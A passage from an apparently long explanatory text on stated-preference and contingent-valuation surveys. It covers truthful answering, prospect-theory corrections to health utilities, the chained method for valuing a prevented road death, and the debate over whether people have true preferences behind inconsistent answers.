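In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2011) reject much of this evidence. They argue that many of the experiments compare real payments with answers to a survey that participants know will have no effect, so the results reveal little about surveys that might affect policy. Others compare pledges with donations. Suppose people value a clean river at £20 each, pledge £30 to encourage the charity, and then give £5 because they hope others will pay. The pledge is six times the donation but only 50% more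 than the value. The objection applies less to the Quebec experiment, where officials were to see the survey results and participants in the paying groups could not rely on others to pay.

Some surveyors try to reduce the bias by warning respondents that people often say yes in surveys and then vote no. Carson and Groves point out that this warning may make a respondent wonder whether the project is worse than it sounds, or whether other people will avoid paying. She may then offer less without answering more truthfully. Tests of such warnings have given inconsistent results.

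Carson and Groves also note that polls taken shortly before a referendum usually predict the result well. This is good evidence that people will say truthfully how they intend to vote, but weaker evidence that their values are coherent, because a vote on cleaning four rivers for £40 doesn't show what the same voters would pay for each river.

### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

Official and academic guidance favours a single yes-or-no question, the format that gives respondents the best incentive to answer truthfully. The US expert panel recommended it in 1993, as did Robert Johnston and colleagues in 2017. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, call it the accepted "gold standard", but they also show how little it reveals. A yes to £20 shows only that the respondent would pay at least £20.

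One reanalysis covered 120 sets of survey answers from 51 published articles. In 22% of the comparisons between two prices, support was higher at the higher price. Small samples may explain much of this, since the surveys tested each price on only about 71 people on average. A more serious problem is that, on average, 23% of people still said yes at or near the highest price, so the analyst has to guess how much more they would have paid.

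Suppose 70% of people accept £5, 40% accept £10 and 23% accept £20, the highest price in the survey. A cautious analyst assumes that everyone would pay only the highest amount they are known to accept. The average is then

(30% × £5) + (17% × £10) + (23% × £20) = £7.80

If the 23% would really pay £60 on average, the figure rises to £17. Both figures fit the same answers. Whitehead and colleagues found that the choice of statistical method can change the estimate substantially, so even a survey that gives people good reasons to answer truthfully may not give a planner a reliable average.

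Carson and Groves accept that the conditions for truthful answers are often hard to meet and sometimes impossible. They also think researchers may reasonably choose a format with weaker incentives to answer truthfully if it provides more information.

### Discovered or constructed preferences

Even a truthful respondent may not know what a river is worth to her. Charles Plott, who helped repeat the mug experiment with carefully trained participants, argued in 1996 that people discover their preferences through practice. In his account, inexperienced people rely on rules of thumb and look irrational. With repetition and feedback, they begin to choose consistently, and eventually they take account of how other rational people will behave. If he is right, contradictory survey answers are a sign that respondents need more practice.

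The psychologist Paul Slovic took the opposite view, that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. If so, the wording, the order of the questions and any numbers people see help create the answer. Kingsley (2009) explains in a draft paper, *The Role of Preference Uncertainty in the Willingness to Pay*, that under both theories, inexperienced people can contradict themselves. The theories differ over whether practice leads people to a value that doesn't depend on where they started.

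Two decision researchers, John Payne and David Schkade, looked for such a value in a survey about five environmental programmes to improve visibility in the Grand Canyon, protect migratory birds, protect salmon, prevent oil spills and return red wolves to the Great Smoky Mountains. Respondents learned about all five at the start and then valued them in random order. They valued each programme more highly when it came first. This is consistent with coherent preferences, but the total for all five should be the same in any order.

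The Environmental Law Institute's summary of their talk reports that people gave higher values to clean air, birds and salmon when they had valued oil spills first and wolves second than when the order was reversed. They seem to have judged later programmes against the first sum they named. Telling them about all five programmes in advance did not prevent this. Carson and Groves could object that people named amounts instead of voting, but it is hard to see what anyone would gain by offering more for salmon after valuing oil spills first.

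The answers were still partly consistent. Respondents valued preventing oil spills most however the researchers asked, and their importance ratings distinguished the programmes more reliably than the amounts of money they stated. Payne concluded that people may have stable attitudes to environmental problems without having a stable price for each.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported a more extreme case in 2003. They asked American students whether they would buy products such as wine and chocolates at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy. Those with higher numbers offered more on average, yet nearly all the students offered more for the better of two wines. Ariely and his colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that people's values are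 consistent with one another once they have a starting point, but the starting point can be arbitrary. The size of the effect is in doubt, because Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects with similar goods in 2012, and none with lotteries.

Coherent arbitrariness would be a problem for planners because a survey could pass many consistency checks and still give the wrong total. If seeing an irrelevant number doubled every value people gave, they would still rank the rivers in the same order and offer more for four rivers than for one. Planners could detect the problem only by comparing these answers with those of people who had seen a different number.

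Practice sometimes reduces contradictions. Kingsley had students make many choices between pairs of items, including college souvenirs and local public goods, before they traded a college mug. Compared with students who hadn't practiced, buyers offered more and sellers asked for less, and the gap between WTP and WTA disappeared. But students can easily imagine using a mug, and nobody showed that the same exercise would settle their values for a wetland.

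According to Kingsley, the gap tends to disappear over successive rounds of an auction when participants' own bids set the price, but it usually persists when the experimenter draws the price at random. This may be because competition teaches people to bid what a good is worth to them, or because they see what others would pay and move their bids towards that price, which economists call shaping. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested for shaping in 2003 and found signs that people adjusted their bids towards the price they had just seen.

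If shaping explains the result, two groups with the same tastes could settle on different prices, and each would look consistent. Repeating a survey and telling respondents what others offered might then produce agreement without making the answers a better guide to what people want.

Market prices can also make people's answers more consistent. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports 22 studies that compare people's choices with the amounts they say they would pay. In one, people considered two macarons delivered soon or three delivered a week later. Among those who chose directly, 43% preferred the three when the earlier delivery was immediate, and 88% did when both deliveries were about a year away. Among those who stated an amount for each option, the shares were 76% and 88%. The researchers attribute the smaller shift to people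 thinking of what similar goods cost when they name an amount, but there are no such prices for a river or the wood.

### Noise and contradiction

Some inconsistencies may be simple mistakes. When experimenters offer people the same choice between two lotteries twice, about a quarter of the choices typically change. A researcher who compares answers to two different questions should therefore expect some inconsistency even from people with stable preferences.

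Noise can also create what looks like a systematic contradiction. Suppose 100 people all value a gamble at £16. Researchers ask them to choose between the gamble and a guaranteed £14, and separately to state the gamble's value. Without mistakes, everyone would choose the gamble and state a value above £14. But if people make more mistakes when choosing than when stating values, 40 might take the £14 while only 20 state a value below it. People would then seem more cautious when choosing, although their preferences are the same in both tasks.

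O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out how much of this kind of disagreement could come from random error. They examined 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 from two recent papers. In about 70–80% of them, more people chose the safer option than gave values that favoured it, which economists have usually taken as evidence against stable preferences. Yet stable preferences combined with random error could explain the results of 80–90% of the experiments.

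The earlier research may have used weak tests. In the two recent papers, the same people had both made choices and stated values, so O'Donoghue and colleagues could compare each person's answers. They divided these data into 84 groups and rejected the hypothesis of stable preferences in about 80% of them. People were more cautious when choosing in roughly half of the groups, and more cautious when stating values in the rest. These results depend on the assumption that preferences and errors follow normal, bell-shaped distributions, so a rejection could mean that this assumption is wrong. Even so, the study makes it hard to attribute all the inconsistency to noise.

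Whether noise matters to a planner depends on the question format. When people name amounts, random errors tend to cancel out, as in the British road-safety survey, so they can't explain why the average values of four rivers add up to more than the average value of all four together. In yes-or-no surveys, however, careless answers don't cancel out. Suppose 5% of people would really pay £100, but one respondent in five answers by tossing a coin. The share who say yes will be

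(80% × 5%) + (20% × 50%) = 14%

Nearly three times as many people then appear willing to pay £100 as really are. This is one way surveys can overstate support at the highest prices, and a larger sample won't correct it.

### Leaving people out

Analysts often exclude people who give suspicious answers. They commonly look for protesters, who reject a project for reasons other than its value to them. In a US government survey on eight threatened marine species, each respondent answered three questions, choosing each time between no further action and two programmes at different costs. The government's analysts classified people as protesters if they chose no action every time and then said, for example, that they distrusted the government or would not pay higher taxes for any reason. About 2,800 people met this definition.

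Leamer and Lustig (2017), in *Inferences from stated preference surveys when some respondents do not compare costs*, argue that this catches only one kind of unsuitable answer. Protesters pull the average down, but people who choose the most protection at any price push it up. They therefore fitted a statistical model to the answers of 11,459 respondents. In the model, each person either weighs benefits against costs or follows a fixed rule.

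| How people answered | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Weighed benefits against costs | 22.4% |
| Always chose no action | 24.6% |
| Chose the most improvement, whatever it cost | 12.4% |
| Chose the cheaper programme, whatever it achieved | 8.7% |
| Always picked the programme in the same position | 4.2% |
| Chose more or less at random | 27.8% |

The model doesn't assign anyone to a rule with certainty. It gives each person's answers a weight equal to the probability that the person was weighing benefits against costs. To take a simplified case, suppose half the population weighs them and half always chooses no action. If someone who weighs them would reject three cheap programmes 10% of the time, the probability that a person who rejected all three was weighing them is

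(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%

Her answers therefore hardly affect the estimate. If the programmes were so expensive that someone weighing them would reject all three 80% of the time, the probability would be 44%.

Screening can change the result greatly. Leamer and Lustig cite an Irish survey on rural landscapes by Danny Campbell and colleagues, who estimated that 65.2% of respondents ignored the costs. Allowing for this reduced estimated WTP from $163–$221 to $49–$109. Leamer and Lustig found a similar fall in the marine survey, but both their estimate of WTP and the share of people who weighed benefits against costs changed considerably when they altered the list of rules respondents might have followed. Nobody knows which list is right, and although an analyst who allows for too few rules treats careless answers as values, adding more may explain away answers that people meant.

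Someone who rejects three cheap programmes may be a protester, but she may also be poor or care little about sea turtles. Someone who always chooses the most protection may not have read the prices or may sincerely believe that the country should save a species at almost any cost. Screening for people who trade benefits against money favours those who answer as consumers rather than as citizens. In the marine survey, the resulting values mainly reflect the answers of less than a quarter of respondents, though the whole country would pay for the programme.

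Excluding some respondents can decide whether a project goes ahead. Suppose a quarter of respondents refuse to pay anything for a safer road and the rest offer £20 on average. The overall average is £15 if the analyst counts the refusals as zeros, and £20 if she drops them and assumes those people would have answered like everyone else. The £15 million road scheme described earlier only breaks even at £15, but at £20 its benefits exceed its cost by £5 million. Zero is probably too low for someone who wants the road but objects to the tax, and £20 is probably too high for someone who never drives. Analysts should therefore set their exclusion rules before they see the answers, apply them to people who ignore costs as well as people who refuse to pay, and publish the result with and without the excluded respondents.

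## How can inconsistent answers be corrected with a model of how people choose?

An analyst can adjust inconsistent answers instead of excluding the people who gave them. This requires a theory of how people choose, which the analyst uses to estimate how much a question raised or lowered the answers and then to remove that effect. Health economists have developed this approach furthest, because their surveys can produce two different utilities for the same illness.

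### One state of health, two utilities

In the hospital questions for the UK transport department, respondents compared having an injury for certain with taking a risky treatment. Decision researchers call this a probability-equivalence question, and health economists call it a standard gamble. Under expected utility theory, the utility of the injured state is *p*, the chance of success that the respondent names.

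A certainty-equivalence question keeps the gamble fixed and asks which certain outcome would be just as good. Imagine a woman who faces 20 more years of life with back pain. In a probability-equivalence question, she says she would need a 90% chance of success before risking a treatment that gives her 20 healthy years if it works and kills her if it fails. Her answer gives back pain a utility of 0.90. Some days later, the interviewer describes the same treatment, again with a 90% chance of success, and asks how many years with back pain would be as good. To be consistent, she has to say 20. Instead, she says 22. If every year counts equally, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 20, or 18, healthy years, so each year with back pain is worth

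18 ÷ 22 = 0.82

A cure therefore gains 0.10 QALYs a year on her first answer and 0.18 on her second. Her first answer also implies that she would rather live 21 years with back pain than take the gamble, while her second implies the reverse.

In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) tested the two methods by asking people one kind of question and later a matching question of the other kind. Probability equivalence gave higher utilities. According to Sugden, studies usually find that people behave as if they were more averse to risk when they state a probability than when they state an outcome. In a Spanish study by José Luis Pinto-Prades and José María Abellán-Perpiñán, the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the procedure used.

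### Probability weighting

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers an explanation with two parts. One is loss aversion, which makes the risk of death weigh heavily on someone who thinks of her back pain as her starting point. The other is probability weighting, which means that people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A treatment that fails 1% of the time can seem much worse than one that never fails, while one that fails 41% of the time seems hardly worse than one that fails 40% of the time.

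In a later version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) described the weight that people give to a probability *p* with the formula

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ ÷ [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The further γ falls below 1, the more people exaggerate small probabilities and play down large ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and a median loss-aversion weight, λ, of 2.25. With these values of γ, people treat a 90% chance of a gain as if it were about 71%, and a 10% chance of a loss as if it were about 17%. The weight equals the probability somewhere between 30% and 40%.

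### The corrected utility

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed using prospect theory to interpret survey answers while keeping expected utility as the rule for making decisions. They argued that a theory can be a good standard for choosing between treatments and still be a poor description of how respondents answer questions.

Let *u* be the utility of back pain, with death at 0 and full health at 1. In the probability-equivalence question, the woman takes back pain as her reference point. Successful treatment is then a gain of 1 − *u*, and death is a loss of *u*. Let *w*⁺ be her weighting of probabilities for gains and *w*⁻ her weighting for losses. The treatment seems as good as staying as she is when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

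*w*⁺(*p*) × (1 − *u*) = λ × *w*⁻(1 − *p*) × *u*

Collecting the terms in *u* gives the corrected utility:

*u* = *w*⁺(*p*) ÷ [*w*⁺(*p*) + λ*w*⁻(1 − *p*)]

If she weighted probabilities accurately and gave losses no extra weight, this would reduce to *u* = *p*. For her actual answer of 0.90, the weights are

*w*⁺(0.9) = 0.938 ÷ (0.938 + 0.245)^(1/0.61) = 0.712

*w*⁻(0.1) = 0.204 ÷ (0.204 + 0.930)^(1/0.69) = 0.170

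and the corrected utility is

*u* = 0.712 ÷ (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) = 0.65

Loss aversion alone would lower her 0.90 to 0.80, and probability weighting alone would lower it to 0.81.

The certainty-equivalence answer needs a different correction. That question asks her to find the number of years with back pain, so she can't easily use it as her reference point. Evidence suggests that people compare every outcome with death instead, so all outcomes are gains and loss aversion has no effect. The correction only has to account for how she weights the 90%, which gives a utility of 0.712 × 20 ÷ 22, also 0.65.

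The two values agree because 22 years is almost exactly what the model predicts from her first answer. If she had said 25, the uncorrected utilities would have been 0.90 and 0.72, and the corrected ones 0.65 and 0.57, so the correction would have removed more than half of the gap.

The size of the correction depends on the answer:

| Stated chance of success, *p* | Corrected utility, *u* |
|---|---|
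| 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 |

Near the top of the scale, the correction turns small differences between answers into large differences in utility. Answers of 0.95 and 0.99 differ by 0.04 before the correction and by 0.15 after it. A survey that uses the correction therefore needs precise answers about small risks of death, which are the risks people find hardest to think about.

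### Testing the correction

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker tried their correction formulas on the answers of 48 people, after excluding two who refused to make trade-offs and one other. The experiment used three methods: probability equivalence, certainty equivalence and a trade-off method that compares pairs of gambles with the same probabilities. Any distortion of those probabilities affects both gambles equally, so the trade-off method can measure utility without correcting for it. The probability and certainty equivalence methods gave systematically different utilities, but the discrepancy disappeared after the correction.

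The result is impressive because the researchers used existing estimates from prospect theory rather than searching for parameters that would close the gap. But agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, since both corrected values could be wrong in the same direction. The researchers recommended the formulas only as a substitute for asking respondents in person to reconsider their inconsistent answers, which is rarely practical in a national survey.

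Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) then ran a larger test in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*. They paid 65 economics students in Murcia €36 each to value two health states by five methods, in hour-long sessions at least a week apart. Three of the methods compared a guaranteed outcome with a gamble, and two compared one gamble with another. Prospect theory fitted the data best of the theories they tried, but its advantage over expected utility came entirely from the questions with a guaranteed outcome. When both options were risky, expected utility already gave consistent results.

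A simpler remedy may therefore be to offer respondents two risky treatments instead of a risky one and a certain one. The surveyor would then not need to measure anyone's loss aversion or probability weighting. However, the evidence that the two methods comparing gambles agree with each other comes from one experiment with students, who seem to have exaggerated small probabilities less than people in most earlier studies.

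### The choice of reference point

The formula for *u* assumes that respondents take the certain state of health as their reference point. Someone who has always been healthy might instead start from full health and see both back pain and death as losses, while someone who focuses on the danger of dying might start from death and see everything else as a gain.

van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, compared the three assumptions. They asked 45 healthy people to value six descriptions of rheumatoid arthritis, using both standard gambles and time trade-offs, and applied Tversky and Kahneman's parameters to everyone. An answer of 0.90 becomes 0.83 if respondents see only losses, 0.71 if they see only gains, and 0.65 if they see a mixture.

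On average, the version with only gains came closest to the time trade-off values, but van Osch and colleagues favoured the mixed version because the certain state stays fixed while the interviewer varies the gamble, and because the instructions asked people to imagine already being in that state. They concluded that time trade-off values must be too high as well. Their psychological argument is reasonable, but they used agreement between methods as evidence when assessing some corrections and set it aside when choosing the best one. Without independent evidence about reference points, an analyst who picks the version that best matches the time trade-off values could pick the wrong one.

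### Average parameters and individual ones

Applying Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters to everyone assumes that all respondents distort questions to the same degree, which is almost certainly false. In the 2001 experiment, answers to the third probability-equivalence question ranged from 0.20 to 0.99. Some of that range reflects different tastes and some reflects different attitudes to risk, but an average correction can't separate the two. If two women both answer 0.95, one because she minds pain less than most people and the other because she dreads losses, they get the same corrected value.

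Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured the distortions for each of 99 students in Rotterdam, two of whom they later excluded. The median λ was 2, close to Tversky and Kahneman's figure, but λ was 1 or less for a quarter of the students and at least 3.52 for another quarter. The students also weighted probabilities much more accurately than the standard parameters imply, with a median γ of 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses.

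These differences matter a great deal for someone who answers 0.90:

| Assumption | Corrected utility |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.90 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's parameters | 0.65 |
| The same weighting, but λ = 1 | 0.81 |
| The same weighting, but λ = 3.52 | 0.54 |
| Median parameters from the Rotterdam students | 0.77 |

Errors in individual values partly cancel out when a planner needs only an average. If everyone in a population answered 0.90, but half had a λ of 1 and half a λ of 3.5, their average corrected utility would be 0.68, close to the 0.65 produced by using a λ of 2.25 for everyone. Choosing the wrong typical parameters causes larger errors because it shifts everyone's values in the same direction. If about half of American adults are loss-tolerant, as Chapman and colleagues found with gambles over money, using a λ of 2.25 would make their average utilities far too low.

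Prospect theory may also be a poor guide. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout concluded from their experiments that the theory would have to explain people's choices much better before anyone could take it seriously. A formula that describes typical choices badly can still make two averages match, but the match gives little reason to trust the resulting number.

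### Correcting time trade-offs

Lipman and colleagues also corrected time trade-offs. These involve no probabilities, but the years of life that people give up can still loom large. Let *s* be the number of healthy years a person finds acceptable, as a share of the longer period in poor health. Moving to the shorter, healthier life gains her 1 − *u* in each of the years she keeps and costs her *u* in each of the years she gives up. If every year counts equally, the two options seem equally good when

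*s* × (1 − *u*) = λ × (1 − *s*) × *u*

which gives

*u* = *s* ÷ [*s* + λ(1 − *s*)]

If λ is 2 and a person considers eight healthy years as good as ten years with an illness, the corrected utility of the illness is 0.67 instead of 0.80. Lipman and colleagues also allowed for people valuing later years differently from earlier ones, and estimated this difference for each student.

The students imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. They valued three states of health, and the averages were as follows:

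| State of health | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Corrected time trade-off | Corrected standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with walking and usual activities | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| Moderate problems with walking, slight pain, slight problems with usual activities | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Severe pain, moderate problems with walking and usual activities, slight problems with self-care | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

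For the mildest state, the gap between the methods fell from 0.085 to 0.014, and none of the three remaining gaps was statistically significant. This improvement depended on letting each student's weighting take any shape. When Lipman and colleagues fitted Tversky and Kahneman's curve to each student instead, gaps of about 0.1 remained. The standard curve fitted some students badly, so measuring people individually was not enough.

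The corrected values are very low. A utility of 0.492 implies that people would give up about half their remaining lives to get rid of slight problems with walking and usual activities. The official Dutch value for the same state is 0.876. Students gave the state a low score even before the correction, and young, healthy people may be unusually impatient with minor disability, but the correction widened the gap from the official value. Of the 97 students, 29 had valued a state below another that was worse in some respects and better in none. Excluding these students did not change the main results.

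In Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), *The Corrective Approach*, the same researchers pointed out that a correction could bring the two methods together just by squeezing every value towards the middle of the scale, which would reveal nothing about health. A formula that assigned 0.5 to every answer, for example, would close the gap completely. Their figures suggest that squeezing is only part of the explanation. The correction reduced the difference between the mildest and the worst of the three states by about a fifth, but the gap between the methods by around 70% to 85%.

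### Which treatments would gain

Corrected utilities would change which treatments a health service funds. Full health stays at 1 while every illness moves down, so the distance between slight illness and full health grows. Lipman and colleagues call this the perfect health gap. Using the students' standard-gamble values, the yearly gains from three kinds of treatment would be:

| Treatment | QALYs gained each year, uncorrected | QALYs gained each year, corrected |
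|---|---|---|
| Cures the middle state completely | 0.294 | 0.544 |
| Improves the worst state to the middle one | 0.188 | 0.137 |
| Keeps someone alive in the middle state | 0.706 | 0.456 |

If the complete cure costs €20,000 a year, its cost per QALY falls from about €68,000 to €36,800. With time trade-offs it falls from about €50,600 to €35,800, so the two methods now give nearly the same result. But at the same price, the cost per QALY of a drug that extends life in the middle state rises from about €28,300 to €43,900. Partial relief also looks less cost-effective. Many treatments for chronic illness relieve it without curing it, so adopting these values would shift money away from patients whom treatment can help but not cure.

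When Lipman and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019, no country had included the correction in its guidelines, and only one study, for Spain, had produced a complete set of corrected values. They thought researchers should first check whether corrected values reflect people's preferences better than uncorrected ones, for instance by showing respondents both in interviews. In *Attention allocation in health state valuation*, Lipman (2023) later examined another assumption, that the corrections match what respondents pay attention to when they answer.

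A health service can still take loss aversion into account after removing it from the survey answers. Lipman and colleagues suggest that officials could add an explicit premium for preventing a loss of health if they believe that losing health matters more than regaining it. Health services already make a similar adjustment for time when they discount future benefits at an official rate. A visible premium is easier to debate than one hidden in the utilities, and officials can set it to zero. They would still have to choose the reference point, since a drug that stops arthritis from getting worse prevents a loss compared with the patient's health today but provides a gain compared with the health she expects next year without the drug.

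The same reasoning could correct money values. In the simple model of loss aversion, willingness to pay (WTP) is *G* ÷ λ and willingness to accept (WTA) is λ*G*, so multiplying them cancels λ and gives

*G* = √(WTP × WTA)

For the households that would pay £100 to keep the wood but want £328 to give it up, *G* is £181. The 10,000 households would lose £1.81 million in total, so the road, worth £2 million to drivers, would narrowly pass. This result depends on the assumption that loss aversion causes the gap between the two answers. If the households are bargaining, or don't know what the wood is worth to them, the model gives no reason to choose £181 over any other number between their answers.

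### Pricing an injury to value a death

Britain's official value for preventing a road death comes from a different procedure, which also relies on a model of choice. The first British survey asked people directly about tiny changes in risk, and many ignored the size of the change. In 1999 Carthy and colleagues reported the chained method, which avoids this problem. People first put a price on a minor injury, which they can picture, and then answer questions about gambles, from which the analyst works out how many times worse they consider death. The analyst multiplies the price by that number to get the value of preventing a death.

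Here is a chain with invented numbers. A man would pay £500 to avoid a minor injury. To escape that injury, he would accept at most a 1 in 20 chance of a serious one, so on expected utility theory the serious injury is 20 times as bad. To escape the serious injury, he would accept at most a 1 in 200 chance of death, so death is 200 times as bad as the serious injury. The value of preventing a death is then

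£500 × 20 × 200 = £2,000,000

Nobody has to say what they would pay for a reduction in risk of 1 in 100,000. But errors in the chain's three numbers multiply. If each number is 20% too high, the result is 73% too high, and if each is 20% too low, it is 49% too low.

The way analysts average the answers can matter even more. Suppose one person would accept a 1 in 100 chance of death to avoid the serious injury, and another would accept only 1 in 1,000. Averaging the two probabilities makes death 182 times as bad as the injury. Converting each person's answer to a multiple first, and then averaging 100 and 1,000, makes it 550 times as bad. If the serious injury is valued at £10,000, the value of preventing a death is £1.8 million by the first method and £5.5 million by the second.

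The gambles in the chain are also probability-equivalence questions, so prospect theory applies to them too. Someone who exaggerates small probabilities and dreads losses will refuse even a slight risk of death, which makes death look worse relative to the injury. Using Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, the answer of 1 in 200 implies that death is only about 18 times as bad as the serious injury. Correcting that one step would cut the £2 million to about £177,000. Few officials would accept that figure, and they would have good reason to doubt a correction whose effect is largest at probabilities where the weighting formula is hardest to check. But if they reject the correction here, they need a reason to trust uncorrected answers to the gambles.

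### The dispute over the British figure

Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at Bristol, and his colleague Geoffrey Vaughan re-examined the 1999 study in *Testing the validity of the "value of a prevented fatality"*. They found that the study failed numerous tests of validity and argued that the researchers' own data undermined the version of the chain that runs through two injuries. According to The London Economic, Thomas also objected that the official value relied on the answers of just 167 people.

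Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2015), again including Jones-Lee and Loomes, defended the work in *Response to 'Testing the validity of the "value of prevented fatality"'*. Thomas and Vaughan rejected the defence in a reply published alongside it. The argument is hard to settle because nobody has an independent value for preventing a death to compare the result with. If researchers could measure that value reliably by asking about it directly, they wouldn't need the chain. They can still check parts of the chain, for example by asking people to price the serious injury directly and seeing whether the answer is close to £10,000. A large difference would show that at least one step was wrong, though agreement would not prove that the final value was right.

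A philosophical objection applies even if the numbers are sound. In *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, Wolff asks whether willingness-to-pay methods fit the official account of the figure as a value for small changes in risk. In the chained method, respondents put a price on an injury and imagine choosing a treatment that might kill them. Using their answers to price slightly safer roads assumes that they would treat a 1 in 200 risk in hospital and a 1 in 100,000 risk on the road consistently.

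The official value is still in use despite the criticism. The Department for Transport updates it in line with national income per head, so answers from the late 1990s still affect it. In *What is the value of life?*, Thomas and Waddington put it at £1.8 million in 2016 prices. In 2019 at least eight government agencies, including the regulators of nuclear power and workplace safety, were using a figure of about that size, according to the University of Bristol's *Fatal flaws in UK Government's price of a life*. The Health and Safety Executive's *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* considered whether the government needs large new surveys to update the values of a year of life and of a QALY, and whether it could make them compatible with the value of preventing a death.

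Thomas's work has produced much higher figures, but they differ. His review with Waddington suggested between £16 million and £22 million, while the alternative he proposed in 2019 gave £8.59 million. If a road scheme costs £15 million and prevents ten deaths, its benefits exceed its cost by £3 million at the official value and by about £71 million at £8.59 million. Evidence that a survey was flawed gives officials a reason to replace its result, but not a way to choose among these figures.

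## Do people have true preferences behind their inconsistent answers?

The woman with back pain gave answers that implied utilities of 0.90 and 0.82, and the correction based on prospect theory turned both into about 0.65. A health service could claim that 0.65 is her true valuation, which the wording of the questions had hidden. Or it could admit that it needs a single number and has derived one from her answers by rules it is willing to defend. Sugden calls the first approach debiasing and the second regularisation. The arithmetic can be identical, but debiasing involves a claim about her mind that could be false.

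### The case for debiasing

Debiasers still assume, as economists used to, that each person has coherent preferences and that these measure the person's welfare. They drop only the assumption that choices and answers reliably reveal those preferences. An analyst who knows how much a question exaggerates people's aversion to losses could subtract the effect, just as someone who knows how much direct sun raises a thermometer's reading can work out the air temperature.

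Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, who proposed the health correction in 2001, partly saw it this way. They wrote that inconsistent answers prove biases are present, though they blamed the surveys rather than the respondents. They also conceded that the existence of true preferences was controversial.

Two American papers made debiasing influential in 2003, one by the economist Colin Camerer and his colleagues and the other by Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Both teams argued that governments and employers could help people avoid mistakes in their private lives. Sunstein and Thaler define a bad decision as one that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term "preference purification" for trying to work out what people would have preferred under those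 conditions.

A person's true preference is sometimes easy to identify. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of energy companies that sell the same product under different, complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to choose the cheapest. An analyst can safely assume that a household would rather pay less for the same electricity, and so can reasonably call choosing a more expensive tariff a mistake.

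### Which answer was wrong?

Energy tariffs are an easy case because they can be ranked by price, whatever the customer thinks, but most goods in surveys have no such ranking. In the mug experiments, the median owner wanted $7.12 to sell. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler also asked students without a mug to choose between a mug and various amounts of money. Their options were the same as the owners', a mug or money, but their median value was only $3.12. It is hard to think of a good reason for such a large difference, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low.

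Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found a similar problem in 1998 when they offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Being hungry today is a poor reason for choosing next week's snack, but recognizing this doesn't settle whether the worker should have an apple or a Mars bar.

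In the most famous example, devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose first between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4.

| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose Gambles 1 and 4, which contradicts expected utility theory. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

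*u*($500,000) > 0.1 × *u*($2,500,000) + 0.89 × *u*($500,000)

Subtracting 0.89 × *u*($500,000) from both sides gives

0.11 × *u*($500,000) > 0.1 × *u*($2,500,000)

The left side is now the expected utility of Gamble 3, and the right side that of Gamble 4. Anyone who prefers Gamble 1 should therefore prefer Gamble 3. But preferring Gambles 2 and 4 is equally consistent with the theory, so we can't tell from the theory which of the two choices was the mistake.

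Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave expected utility theory its best-known set of axioms, admitted in 1954 that he too had chosen Gambles 1 and 4. To resolve the conflict, he imagined each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he chose, so he ignored them. The other 11 tickets in each pair offered a choice between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He preferred the certain sum, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and felt that he had corrected an error.

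Infante and colleagues point out that Savage had only added a third choice to two that were already inconsistent, and had used it to decide which of the two to reverse. They see nothing wrong with that, but the axioms didn't require it. If he had trusted his preference for Gamble 4 more, he could have reversed the other two choices instead and been just as consistent.

### The inner rational agent

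According to Infante and colleagues, debiasers implicitly picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has coherent preferences, but faults in the shell lead to poor information, mistaken calculations and decisions that aren't carried out. Behavioural economists have studied these faults in detail, but they offer no psychological account of how the agent comes to have coherent preferences. Kahneman made a similar complaint in 1996, arguing that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

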